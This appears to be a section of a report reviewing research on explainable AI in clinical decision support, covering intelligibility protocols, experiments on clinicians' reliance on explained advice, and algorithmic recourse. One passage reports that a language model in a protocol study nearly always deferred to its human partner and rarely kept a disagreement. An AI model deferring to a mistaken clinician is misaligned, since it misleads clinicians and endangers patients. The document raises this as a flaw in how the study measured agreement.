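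The tool's main risk is in how it selects studies. The medical literature is so large that a search for supporting evidence will often succeed, even for a poor suggestion. Yang and colleagues want clinicians to accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones, so the tool must also find studies that count against a suggestion. Clinicians also need to check the summaries, because a language model can misstate a result. A newer model would probably summarise better than GPT-3, but clinicians would still need a link to the original study to verify the summary.

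### Disagreeing by rules

Colleagues also challenge each other's conclusions. If one doctor says that an X-ray is clear, another can point to a shadow, and the first may reconsider. Most explanation methods don't allow this, because information passes only from the system to the person. In *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022) argue that each side should be able to understand and use what the other provides. They retell a story from 1977, when chess masters failed to beat a computer that had stored the right move for every position in one type of endgame. The masters wanted to know its strategy, but could only be told that the answer was in the table of stored moves.

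*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) turned this argument into a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. Each side makes a prediction about a case and explains that prediction. The receiver compares both with its own, then replies with one of four tags and its current prediction and explanation. *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) summarises the rules in this way.

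| The receiver agrees with | Reply |
|---|---|
| The prediction and the explanation | Ratify |
| Only one of them | Revise, if the receiver can change its own view; otherwise refute |
| Neither | Reject |

Suppose the invented hospital's system predicts a 45% risk because the patient has been admitted twice, takes eight medicines and lives alone. The nurse refutes this because the patient's sister moved in last month. The system corrects the entry about living alone and revises its prediction to 27%, which the nurse ratifies. In the sample conversation from iSee, a clinician pointed out a missed fracture and the chatbot replied with its accuracy rate, which would not be a valid move under the protocol.

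Baskar and colleagues define understanding by the tags alone. A session is one-way intelligible for a participant who sends at least one "ratify" or "revise" and never sends "reject". It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both participants. The session with the nurse is two-way intelligible because she refutes once but then ratifies, and the system revises.

One of their case studies comes from an earlier system for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Neural networks looked for signs such as an enlarged heart, and a decision tree combined the results. For one image, the system predicted "not Covid", citing low probabilities of air-space opacification (cloudy areas in the lung), emphysema, a collapsed lung and scarring, and a high probability of an enlarged heart. A senior radiologist said the explanation left out an opacification in the upper part of the right lung that was consistent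 with Covid.

In the protocol's terms, the radiologist refuted the explanation, and the exchange ended because the system had no way to respond. If it had been able to revise, it could have reanalyzed that part of the lung and either changed its prediction or given a reason for keeping it. The radiologist's reply is far more useful than a low satisfaction score because it includes the sign the system missed and its location.

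The radiologist assessed 30 images in all. Baskar and colleagues count 17 of the replies as ratifications, 11 as refutations and 2 as rejections.

| Radiologist's view of the explanation | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The radiologist considered 17 explanations sufficient and judged all 17 of those predictions correct, compared with 4 of the other 13. This suggests that an expert can treat a poor explanation as a sign of a poor prediction. But the same person judged both, and someone who thinks a prediction is wrong will probably find fault with the reasons for it.

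Oddly, only the 17 ratified cases count as one-way intelligible for the radiologist under this definition, although nobody could have pointed out the missing opacification without understanding the explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues had earlier treated a refutation as a sign of understanding. Baskar and colleagues don't count a refutation by itself because the tag can't show whether someone understood a message and disagreed or couldn't follow it. This precaution is reasonable, but it can make the protocol undercount exchanges in which an expert catches a mistake.

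### Trying the protocol with language models

Mestha and colleagues tested the protocol with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. In one task, the model diagnosed 20 chest X-rays and explained each diagnosis. No radiologists were available, so the study used a database of expert reports instead, and a second language model judged whether those reports agreed with Claude's. In the other task, the model proposed ways to make 20 drug molecules, and two chemists replied. Each session could last up to ten messages.

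| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays, database | Drugs, chemist with less chemical expertise | Drugs, chemist with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| The human side only ratified | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| The model revised at least once and never refuted or rejected | 15 | 8 | 11 |

The X-ray figures are medians of five runs. Nearly all sessions met the definition of two-way intelligibility, and many that began with a disagreement ended in agreement. This shows a language model can follow the rules and respond to criticism in ordinary language, which the Covid system couldn't do.

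The study shows little about how experts and models would settle a real disagreement, because the model almost never maintained one. It sent only ratifications and revisions in 19 of the X-ray sessions, all 20 sessions with one chemist and 18 with the other. Deferring to the database was right because its answers counted as correct by definition. But a doctor can be wrong, and a model would score just as well for intelligibility by deferring to a mistaken doctor as to a correct one.

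In the X-ray task, the model became more accurate as sessions went on, but every reply from the database contained the correct diagnosis. The model also revised its answer only if the revision improved its results on a separate set of cases. The sessions with the chemists had no such check, and Mestha and colleagues report that the model could accept a chemist's feedback without performing any better.

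The chemist with less chemical expertise accepted the model's first answer in 12 sessions, and the one with more did so in 7. Mestha and colleagues attribute the difference in intelligible sessions to chance, because the model can propose a different plan each time it gets the same molecule. They may be right, since there were only two chemists. But people who know less about a subject also notice fewer mistakes, so the users who most need protection would score best on a measure that counts agreement. The hospital should therefore record whether the final answer was correct as well as whether the two sides agreed on it.

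### Borrowed authority

Critics could object that a familiar clinical form makes a statistical output look more authoritative than it is. When a ward nurse gives her assessment, the listener can assume that she has seen the patient, knows what matters and will take responsibility for her advice. None of this is true of a system that puts "45%" under the heading "Assessment", but people may still assume it, much as they infer more from a cooperative speaker's words than the words state.

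An interview by Sheng and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. *What-if Analysis* lets clinicians change a patient's data and watch the prediction change. A kidney specialist with 30 years of experience said he could adjust the drugs and doses of a patient with high blood pressure to see how the blood pressure responds. An ordinary prediction model can't show this, just as the invented hospital's model can't show the benefit of stopping a medicine. The display resembles a doctor's own reasoning about treatment so closely that even an expert took it for the same thing. Sheng and colleagues warn that changing one value while holding related ones constant can mislead, but it would be more important to warn that a change in the prediction doesn't show the effect of a treatment.

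Studies of trust support the objection indirectly. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) describes a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust but may also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations too much. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians using a system called AICare became significantly more confident, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate. Their trust could grow when the inputs the system ranked as important matched known disease mechanisms. Neither source isolates the effect of giving explanations a familiar form, because the explanations differed in many other ways.

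Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, defend treating an AI as a member of the clinical team. Teams work better when members know how the others see a task, so an explanation should suit its audience, purpose and language. On this view, explanations must take a familiar form, because many people can't interpret even a simple regression. They also describe the opposing view that the output is only a statistical prediction, and that doctors should be sceptical of it and get more training in statistics. They accept that there are good reasons to distinguish a machine's agency from a person's moral responsibility.

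The two views can be reconciled if the screen shows the source of each statement. A hospital's system can then phrase its output as a colleague would without implying that it has a colleague's authority. Training in statistics would also help, but a nurse with one minute per patient needs to see the source on the screen.

Other responses rely on how the exchange between clinician and system is designed. A clinician who has to decide before seeing the prediction can compare it with her own view, although she may still abandon a correct one. Phrasing advice as options leaves the choice with her, and a protocol that allows her to refute the system lets her use what she knows. One of the intensive-care doctors saw little danger in wrong suggestions, because the team already notes such advice and "respectfully" ignores it. Wrong advice is easiest to ignore when the error is obvious, and the review's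 finding about over-trust suggests that clinicians don't always manage to ignore it.

For the invented patient, the hospital could keep the SBAR order but change the text under the last two headings. "Assessment" would say "Predicted from her record alone", followed by the 45%. "Recommendation" would say "None, because the prediction doesn't show whether a visit would help", with space for the ward nurse, who has seen the patient, to write her own recommendation.

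## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Explanations often raise clinicians' opinion of a system's advice, and some explanations make clinicians more likely to accept it. There is much less evidence that explanations help clinicians decide correctly. In experiments that compared a prediction alone with the same prediction plus an explanation, the explanation usually added little to clinicians' accuracy. In one large experiment, explanations also failed to protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model. None of these experiments measured whether patients' health improved.

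### Liking, following, deciding and health

A study of explanations can measure any of four outcomes, and improving one of them doesn't guarantee an improvement in the next.

| Outcome | How researchers can measure it | Example for the invented nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of trust, usefulness, confidence or effort | She says the chart helps her |
| Following the advice | How often decisions match the advice, or move towards it | She gives more of her visits to flagged patients |
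| Deciding correctly | Comparison with a known right answer | She more often picks the patient who would gain more |
| Patients' health | Comparison of what happens to patients | Fewer of her patients return to hospital |

When the advice is a quantity, such as a dose, researchers can calculate how far someone moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

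Suppose a doctor plans to order two units of blood, the system recommends four, and she orders three. The weight of advice is (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5. It would be the same whether the patient needed four units or two, so it doesn't show whether she was right to change her mind.

For a yes-or-no decision, another formula connects following advice with deciding correctly:

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

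Here p is the share of advice that is right, r is how often clinicians follow right advice, and w is how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose 80% of the advice is right, and clinicians follow 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. Their accuracy is 66%. If an explanation makes them follow both kinds 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises to 72%, although they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If only 30% of the advice were right, the same increase would lower their accuracy from 56% to 52%.

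Appropriate reliance requires clinicians to follow right advice often and wrong advice rarely. A study can measure both rates only if some of the advice is wrong and the researchers know which advice that is.

### Accepting advice about blood products

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before. They made decisions about six vignettes, or short patient descriptions, with help from a decision-support system. The system showed its result alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. A SHAP chart might show how much a low haemoglobin level raised the predicted need for blood. A clinical explanation might add that the patient is already anaemic and faces an operation that tends to cause heavy bleeding.

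Clinicians accepted the system's advice significantly more with SHAP and a clinical explanation than with SHAP alone or the result alone. This gives hospitals that want staff to use a system a good reason to put its output into clinical terms. The experiment did not include the clinical explanation without SHAP, so the SHAP chart may have been unnecessary.

The comparison measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether patients got the right amount of blood. More acceptance would improve decisions if the advice was better than the clinicians' own plans, and worsen them if the advice was poor. Clinicians who trusted the system more and found it easier to use also accepted it more, but this doesn't show that trust caused the acceptance, because people who had already decided to follow the advice may have rated the system more favorably.

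Explanations don't always improve attitudes either. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), adding an explanation to a model's output did not significantly change healthcare professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding. On several of these questions, 57% to 74% had already answered positively after seeing the output alone, which left less room for improvement. Professionals who felt more need to know which features contributed to a prediction found the output alone less helpful for making safe decisions, so explanations may matter more to them than to the group as a whole.

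Nurses and physicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* rated explanations as important before they saw any cases and slightly more important afterwards, though the increase was not statistically significant. They also reported how much the explanations influenced them. These self-reports are useful for choosing a display, but people may not know what influenced them.

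### Negotiating with treatment advice

Doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often have to choose between fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when an AI system advises intensive-care clinicians on this choice. The study had 24 participants: 15 attending physicians (the most senior doctors), six advanced practice providers and three doctors in specialist training.

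The advice came from a version of a model called the AI Clinician, which the researchers rebuilt using the records of 18,143 patients. The model sorts patients into 750 groups, or "states", based on measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. For each state, it estimates which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses gives the best chance of survival. It repeats this every four hours as the patient's condition changes.

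Each clinician made decisions about four past patients while thinking aloud. The patients came in random order, but the four types of display always came in the same order:

1. no AI
2. the recommendation in words
3. the recommendation with a SHAP chart
4. the recommendation with a chart of five possible treatments, showing the model's score for each and how often past clinicians had chosen it

Clinicians rated the AI's usefulness 0.83 points higher on a seven-point scale when they saw the SHAP chart than when they saw the recommendation in words, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they made the same choice as the AI in only about 42% of decisions (about 10 of the 24 per display), whichever version they saw. Without any AI, 33% of their choices (about 8 of 24) matched what it would have recommended.

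Some of that agreement would have occurred anyway. In two of the four cases, the AI recommended the same broad change in treatment that most attending physicians chose without its help, so a clinician who agreed with the AI may have reached the same conclusion independently.

The AI's advice may also have led some clinicians to abandon the usual treatment without adopting the one the AI recommended. Clinicians' choices matched the attending physicians' majority choice 63% of the time without the advice and 50% of the time with it. Of the 36 choices that departed from the majority, only six fully matched the AI's. The differences were not statistically significant, however. Nobody knows which choices were better, because the records can't show how a patient would have responded to a different treatment.

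Sivaraman and colleagues found four patterns in what the clinicians said and did.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own decision every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Followed some parts of the advice and rejected, adjusted or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

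A yes-or-no measure of reliance can misclassify clinicians who negotiate with the model's advice. One doctor didn't necessarily disagree with a small dose of a vasopressor, but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug a couple of hours later if the patient hadn't responded. The measure would count this as rejecting the advice, although the patient might receive both treatments. The doctor's compromise could also be a bad one, because the model had estimated the value of the two treatments together, not of each one separately.

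Even clinicians who ignored the advice sometimes said it affected their confidence. It reassured a few, but more often it made them doubt a decision they then kept. Clinicians also rated the cases as harder when they saw the chart of alternative treatments than when they had no AI. Seeing a case as harder could help if the chart made them think of something they had missed, but it could do harm if they had been right to begin with.

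The SHAP chart showed why the model had put the patient in a particular state, but many clinicians would ask why it recommended one treatment over another for that state. One clinician asked why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would be a reason to start fluids rather than vasopressors, and went against the AI. Even a perfectly faithful SHAP chart couldn't have explained that. This weakens the study as a test of whether explanations in general change decisions, but the study is a realistic example of what happens when a team uses a standard method on an unusual type of model.

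The recommendation was sometimes implausible. One option was 75 mL of fluid over four hours, which a doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the usual guidelines, in which fluids come before vasopressors. A better explanation might have shown them why the model departed from the guidelines, or that the departure was unjustified.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where doctors looked in simulations that showed them safe and unsafe AI recommendations with four types of explanation. The doctors looked significantly more at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, but not appreciably more at any of the explanations. The researchers concluded that explanations did not appear to "rescue" the doctors.

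That is a problem for interfaces that hide explanations until a clinician asks for them, because these interfaces rely on clinicians to check the explanation when something seems wrong. However, eye tracking shows only where someone looked, and a doctor who can see that a dose is dangerous may not need to know how the model arrived at it. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not correlate with how much they looked at them.

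### Spotting a biased or mistaken model

In theory, an explanation can reveal that a model is using the wrong evidence. For example, if a model diagnosed heart failure in almost everyone with a high body mass index, a clinician might notice this in the explanation and disregard the diagnosis. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this works.

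Researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions without them, according to The Hospitalist. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each assessed nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, and the researchers counted how often the clinicians correctly diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

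Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than at baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations, a gain that reflects the combined effect of both. They were 11.3 points less accurate than at baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not reduce this loss.

This study is the most direct test of whether explanations protect clinicians, and it is much larger than most in the field. It also shows why a hospital should look beyond average accuracy. If a model were biased for a tenth of patients and worked normally for the rest, and both figures applied, average accuracy would rise by about 2.8 points, but the affected tenth would get considerably worse diagnoses.

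The result applies only to the explanations the researchers tested, so a different kind might do better. Jabbour takes this view in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, where she calls for tools that explain a model's reasons in a way clinicians can understand. Until someone shows that such a tool works, a hospital should look for bias by testing the model on different groups of patients, rather than rely on clinicians to find it by reading charts.

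Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, gave clinicians wrong advice even more often, though their main aim was to compare explanation methods. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy (five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine) each reviewed ten past Covid-19 cases. A model predicted whether each patient needed to be in hospital or could stay at home. Half of the predictions shown to each clinician were wrong.

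The clinicians saw three explanations for every patient. The first was a SHAP chart. The second was a set of if-then rules from AraucanaXAI, which generates cases similar to the patient's, fits a small decision tree to the model's predictions for them, and converts the tree into rules. The third came from a separate Bayesian network, an interpretable model that links variables by probabilities.

Clinicians preferred SHAP and rated it highest for being understandable and for helping them "take a proper decision". Infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP for 72% of cases, while emergency doctors chose it for 44% and AraucanaXAI for 36%. One emergency doctor said AraucanaXAI's rules resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors keep in mind.

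On average, however, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. They made 100 assessments, 50 of them with wrong predictions. Even if they accepted every right prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. At most 64% of their answers could have matched the patients' recorded outcomes, compared with 50% if they had agreed with every prediction. This happened even though the explanations were faithful to the model. The SHAP explanations matched it in all 50 cases the researchers used, and the AraucanaXAI explanations matched it in 48.

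Clinicians said the explanations helped them decide while accepting most of the model's mistakes. "Actionability" in this study is only a rating of the statement that an explanation helps, so it doesn't show that the explanation changed anyone's decision.

The explanations may not have caused the high agreement. No group saw the predictions without explanations. Clinicians gave their verdict only after seeing all three explanations, so the study can't compare the methods' effects on their decisions. The five correct predictions always came first, to avoid putting clinicians off the system, but this order may also have taught them to trust it. Predictions counted as correct if they matched what happened during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best decision. Interviews with two of the clinicians suggest that the wrongly predicted cases were also harder to judge. Bergomi and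 colleagues recommend that future studies record clinicians' decisions before and after each explanation.

### When explanations appear to improve accuracy

Some experiments find that explanations make clinicians more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one example, but all the diagnostic advice in this pilot study was correct. In the formula above, p is then 1 and accuracy equals r, so anything that makes people agree more often also makes them more accurate. A confident but empty explanation could have the same effect. The study shows that explanations can help people accept good advice, which is useful to know if clinicians are rejecting it. The researchers acknowledge that incorrect advice could impair performance.

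A better test would check whether the content of the explanation matters, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did by showing fraud analysts fake explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar test with clinicians. The researchers created faulty explanations for ten cases by shuffling the features and their contributions, and experts checked that none described a rare but plausible situation. Clinicians chose an insulin dose first on their own, then after seeing the AI's dose, and finally after also seeing the faulty explanation, which they did not know was faulty.

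The researchers scored the results with a measure that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. It would be better to report the two separately. A combined score can make it hard to see how often clinicians become more confident in a wrong dose, which is more dangerous than staying unsure about it.

In another useful design, researchers show the prediction first and add the explanation afterwards, so they can measure the effect of each. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of imaging studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans in three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad explanation, which highlights parts of the scan that influenced the prediction.

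Only the prediction made a significant difference. The extra 0.8 points with the explanation amount to about seven of the 875 readings in each condition. If the readings were independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference would extend about three points either way. The explanation could therefore have had a small benefit that the study couldn't detect, but probably not one as large as the prediction's. The conditions also came in sequence, so practice may have contributed to both improvements.

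### Explanations written by a language model

People may believe a language model's fluent explanation of a prediction more readily than a chart. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment on this led by the department's Orson Xu. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 4 August 2026.

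MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that members of the public diagnosed skin conditions more accurately with help from the AI, largely because they deferred to it. They trusted the language model's explanations whether right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. To give an invented example, "the colour and texture fit this condition" could describe many rashes, while "there is a scaly patch inside the left elbow" is easier to check and disprove.

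Deferring to the AI raises accuracy as long as the AI is right often enough, so the public did improve, but that improvement depends on the quality of the model. Someone who defers to a good tool today has no protection if a worse one replaces it. A patient may also arrive at an appointment convinced of a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor then has to change the patient's mind as well as find the right diagnosis.

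The doctors resisted wrong advice better. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that they also performed best when they saw the prediction without any explanation. The explanation seems to have been a distraction for them at best. MIT IMES reports that incorrect assistance did not mislead clinicians, but Columbia DBMI says that the persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training "though not completely", so a hospital shouldn't assume that its doctors are immune to it.

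People also relied more on the AI when they saw an explanation before they had formed their own view. This supports interfaces that ask for a preliminary diagnosis first, an idea that many clinicians had favoured in interviews. The experiment also included a model designed to perform more equally across skin tones, which improved accuracy and reduced the differences between patients with lighter and darker skin. Improving the model may therefore help patients more than improving its explanations.

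The AI was better than people at recognising subtle disease, while people were better when a photograph contained unusual features or something unrelated to the disease. An explanation could be valuable if it helped a doctor tell these situations apart, but a fluent justification of the diagnosis doesn't necessarily do that.

AICare, the system that made clinicians more confident but not significantly more accurate, shows how a patient's risk has changed over time, which factors influenced the prediction, and how the patient compares with others. It also gives a recommendation written by a language model. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, kidney specialists and obstetricians each worked both with and without AICare. The kidney cases concerned patients with end-stage disease, and the obstetric cases concerned the risk of preterm birth.

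The clinicians also found the work significantly less demanding with AICare. Since accuracy stayed the same, the reduced effort is a benefit in a busy clinic. Their added confidence is less welcome, because it may make them less likely to recheck a wrong diagnosis. The clinicians saw all of AICare's components together, so the study can't show whether the explanations or the prediction caused these effects.

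Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and took slightly longer. The researchers call this "adversarial verification", because the clinicians were trying to challenge the AI's logic. Junior clinicians interacted with the system less. The researchers believe the junior clinicians used it as a framework to organise their own analysis, but they may instead have checked less, and the number of clicks doesn't show which.

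Experience does not always protect clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, so restricting explanations to a hospital's senior staff may not solve the problem. In the 2023 study of healthcare professionals' attitudes, people with less expertise found the model's output more helpful (r = −0.48). But in Pavia, clinicians with more years of experience tended to agree with the predictions more, even though half of these were wrong. The three clinicians who were familiar with AI agreed less, at 70% to 80%.

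The contradiction may be due to chance, since the study by Bergomi and colleagues had only ten participants. The studies also define experience differently. The dermatology experiment compared people with and without medical training, which doesn't show whether a doctor with 20 years of practice resists wrong advice better than one with two. A clinician could also know about skin disease without knowing how AI fails, or the reverse.

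### Simulated cases and small samples

Researchers keep testing explanations, but they don't often test the outcomes that matter most. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied how sonographers respond to a model's predictions and explanations. They write that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions is still poorly understood. Two reviews from the same year help explain why.

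*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) analysed 31 evaluations of clinical decision-support systems. Over 80% used post-hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, and the typical sample had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and confidence, but they often took more mental effort and didn't match the way clinicians reason. The review included only papers from highly ranked journals and conferences, so practice in the field as a whole may well be weaker.

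*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) narrowed 13,860 search results to 274 papers on healthcare applications. It then excluded 84 papers that had no study with users, 39 that did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training judging breast-cancer predictions. Further exclusions left 82 papers. The review notes that most papers in the field measure understanding, trust and performance. Performance can include correct decisions, but the measures listed do not include patients' health.

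The review also excluded 19 papers in which a person or a script stood in for the AI. The aim was to study explanations with the limitations of real systems, which is a good reason. But researchers can control exactly when a simulated AI gives wrong advice, so the review may have missed some useful tests of over-reliance.

Study quality is another problem. The review of imaging studies rated only eight (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and some of those eight provide little evidence about clinical decisions. One carefully compared three explanation methods, but its 118 participants were not medical experts. Another relied only on a survey, in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high ratings for trust and understandability.

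The main experiments differ in how close they come to measuring health.

| Experiment | Participants | Cases | Furthest outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | 63 surgeons and physicians | Six vignettes | Following advice |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | 24 intensive-care clinicians | Four past patients | Following advice |
| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 hospital clinicians | Ten past patients each | Following advice, half of it wrong |
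| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Nine vignettes | Deciding correctly |
| Brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | 25 scans | Deciding correctly |
| AICare | 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians | Sessions with set tasks | Deciding correctly |
| Xu's dermatology experiment | Nearly 800 people, including doctors | Skin conditions | Deciding correctly |

In most of these experiments, clinicians worked from a description, a record or an image and could not examine a patient. Eleven of the 24 intensive-care clinicians said it would help to examine the patient next, for instance by raising the legs to see whether blood pressure responds, or by using ultrasound. One said this would provide better data than the AI had. A screen-based study could therefore exaggerate the influence of AI, because clinicians have little other information. It could also underestimate the value of an explanation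 that shows them what to examine next.

Clinicians in a simulation also don't face the consequences of their decisions. They may accept a recommendation out of curiosity, or study a chart for longer than they could on a ward. They usually see the system for less than an hour, whereas someone who used it for months might learn which explanations to ignore. The mix of right and wrong advice is also artificial. Half of the predictions in the Pavia study were wrong, which helps expose over-reliance but doesn't show how often clinicians would err with a more accurate model.

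Small samples also add uncertainty. When 10 out of 24 decisions match the AI's, a rough 95% interval for the true rate runs from 22% to 61%. Sivaraman and colleagues' data are therefore compatible with explanations having no effect on agreement, or a sizeable effect in either direction. Their interviews are more informative than their percentages, because a dozen clinicians negotiating with the advice are enough to show that this behaviour exists.

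Claims that a model would improve patients' health often come from past records, not from using the model to treat patients. Sivaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that models for treating sepsis could reduce deaths from about 13% to about 5%. They evaluated their own version of the AI Clinician on past patients, giving more weight to those whose treatment happened to match the model's recommendations. If those patients did well because they were less ill at the start, the recommendations will look better than they are. Sivaraman and colleagues also note that nobody had tested the original model prospectively in a clinical setting, and that early-warning systems for sepsis have generally not changed treatment or outcomes.

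To measure the effect of explanations on health directly, the invented hospital would have to compare two groups of patients. Nurses would see the prediction alone for one group, and the prediction with an explanation for the other. Suppose the explanation reduces the share of patients who return to hospital from 15% to 12%. The hospital would need about 2,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it assigned whole wards to one display or the other, because patients on the same ward share nurses and tend to have similar outcomes.

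## What turns an explanation into a conclusion someone can act on?

People can act on an explanation when it helps them choose between actions they are able and allowed to take, and they have evidence that the chosen action will achieve what they want. Most explanation methods only describe a model, so this evidence has to come from another source.

### Concrete and validated actions

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who explain neural networks should judge their work by what it lets people do. They call such work actionable if its findings guide actions with a purpose beyond explaining models, such as making a model safer. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without the findings.

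Work is more actionable when it specifies the action more precisely (concreteness) and has better evidence that the action helps (validation).

| Advice next to the nurse's chart | Concreteness | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| "This may be useful for discharge planning" | Low | Low |
| "Stop three medicines" | High | Low |
| "Book a home visit this week", with a trial in similar patients | High | High |

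The advice to stop three medicines is the most dangerous of these because it sounds as definite as the advice supported by a trial.

Orgad and colleagues end with a checklist for researchers:

1. Define a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify the audience, such as developers, clinicians or policymakers.
3. State which decisions or interventions the findings allow.
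4. Where possible, carry out the action and show its effects.
5. Test it on realistic models and data.
6. Check that it beats simpler methods, works in other settings, doesn't damage unrelated abilities, and gives the audience an explanation they can use.

Comparison with simpler methods is easy to skip. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which ordinary prompting and further training often steered language models better than methods based on the models' internal workings. For the hospital, the simpler method is to show the score without an explanation.

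Orgad and colleagues also answer several objections, including one from the researcher David Bau, who argues that curiosity should guide research because nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful. They agree that exploratory work is valuable, and one of their own examples supports Bau. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described parts of a language model as a memory that stores information under keys. They didn't recommend a specific action, but other researchers later used the idea to edit what models had learned. A reviewer who insisted on a concrete action in 2021 might have rejected the paper.

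Other critics hold that safety should be the only goal, because insights that improve performance could also make dangerous systems more capable. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader goal that includes both safety and performance. Some practitioners doubt that this research can beat the alternatives, and Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of work lack decisive evidence.

Bau's objection is a good reason not to demand immediate uses from every researcher, but it doesn't apply to a hospital buying an explanation tool for its nurses. The hospital should expect both a concrete action and evidence for it.

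### The cheapest change that moves a score

Research on algorithmic recourse uses a narrower meaning of "actionable". It looks for changes that a person could make to get a different result next time, such as raising their income to get a loan. A recourse method is a counterfactual search with two additions, a cost for each change and a list of the changes it may consider:

minimise cost(x, x′) subject to x′ ∈ P(x) and f(x′) < t

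x stands for the person's current inputs, x′ for the changed inputs, P(x) for the permitted set, f for the model's predicted risk and t for the threshold.

Suppose the invented hospital lowers its threshold for flagging patients from 40% to 30%. In log-odds, 30% is ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85. The patient's log-odds are −0.2, so the changes have to lower them by at least 0.65.

| Change | New log-odds | New risk | Obstacle |
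|---|---|---|---|
| Six fewer medicines | −0.8 | 31% | Still above the threshold |
| Seven fewer medicines | −0.9 | 29% | May be unsafe |
| Not living alone | −1.0 | 27% | Outside the hospital's control |
| One fewer past admission | −0.8 | 31% | Impossible, and still above the threshold |
| Two fewer past admissions | −1.4 | 20% | Impossible |

The method recommends the change with the lowest total penalty, and someone has to choose the penalties. If stopping each medicine has a penalty of 1 and finding a companion has a penalty of 5, the method recommends finding a companion. If finding a companion has a penalty of 10, it recommends stopping seven of her eight medicines.

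The permitted set matters even more. Suppose it excludes past admissions and living arrangements, and a pharmacist says the patient could safely stop at most two medicines. The lowest risk she could then reach is 40.1%, so the search finds no solution. That result is more useful to the ward than either of the two changes that would work on paper, because the staff learn that no acceptable change would get her off the list.

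Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactual research for its precise objective, but warn that a faithful counterfactual is useless if it involves changing someone's age or race. One remedy they mention is to offer several different counterfactuals and let people choose. That might suit a loan applicant who could either earn more or borrow less.

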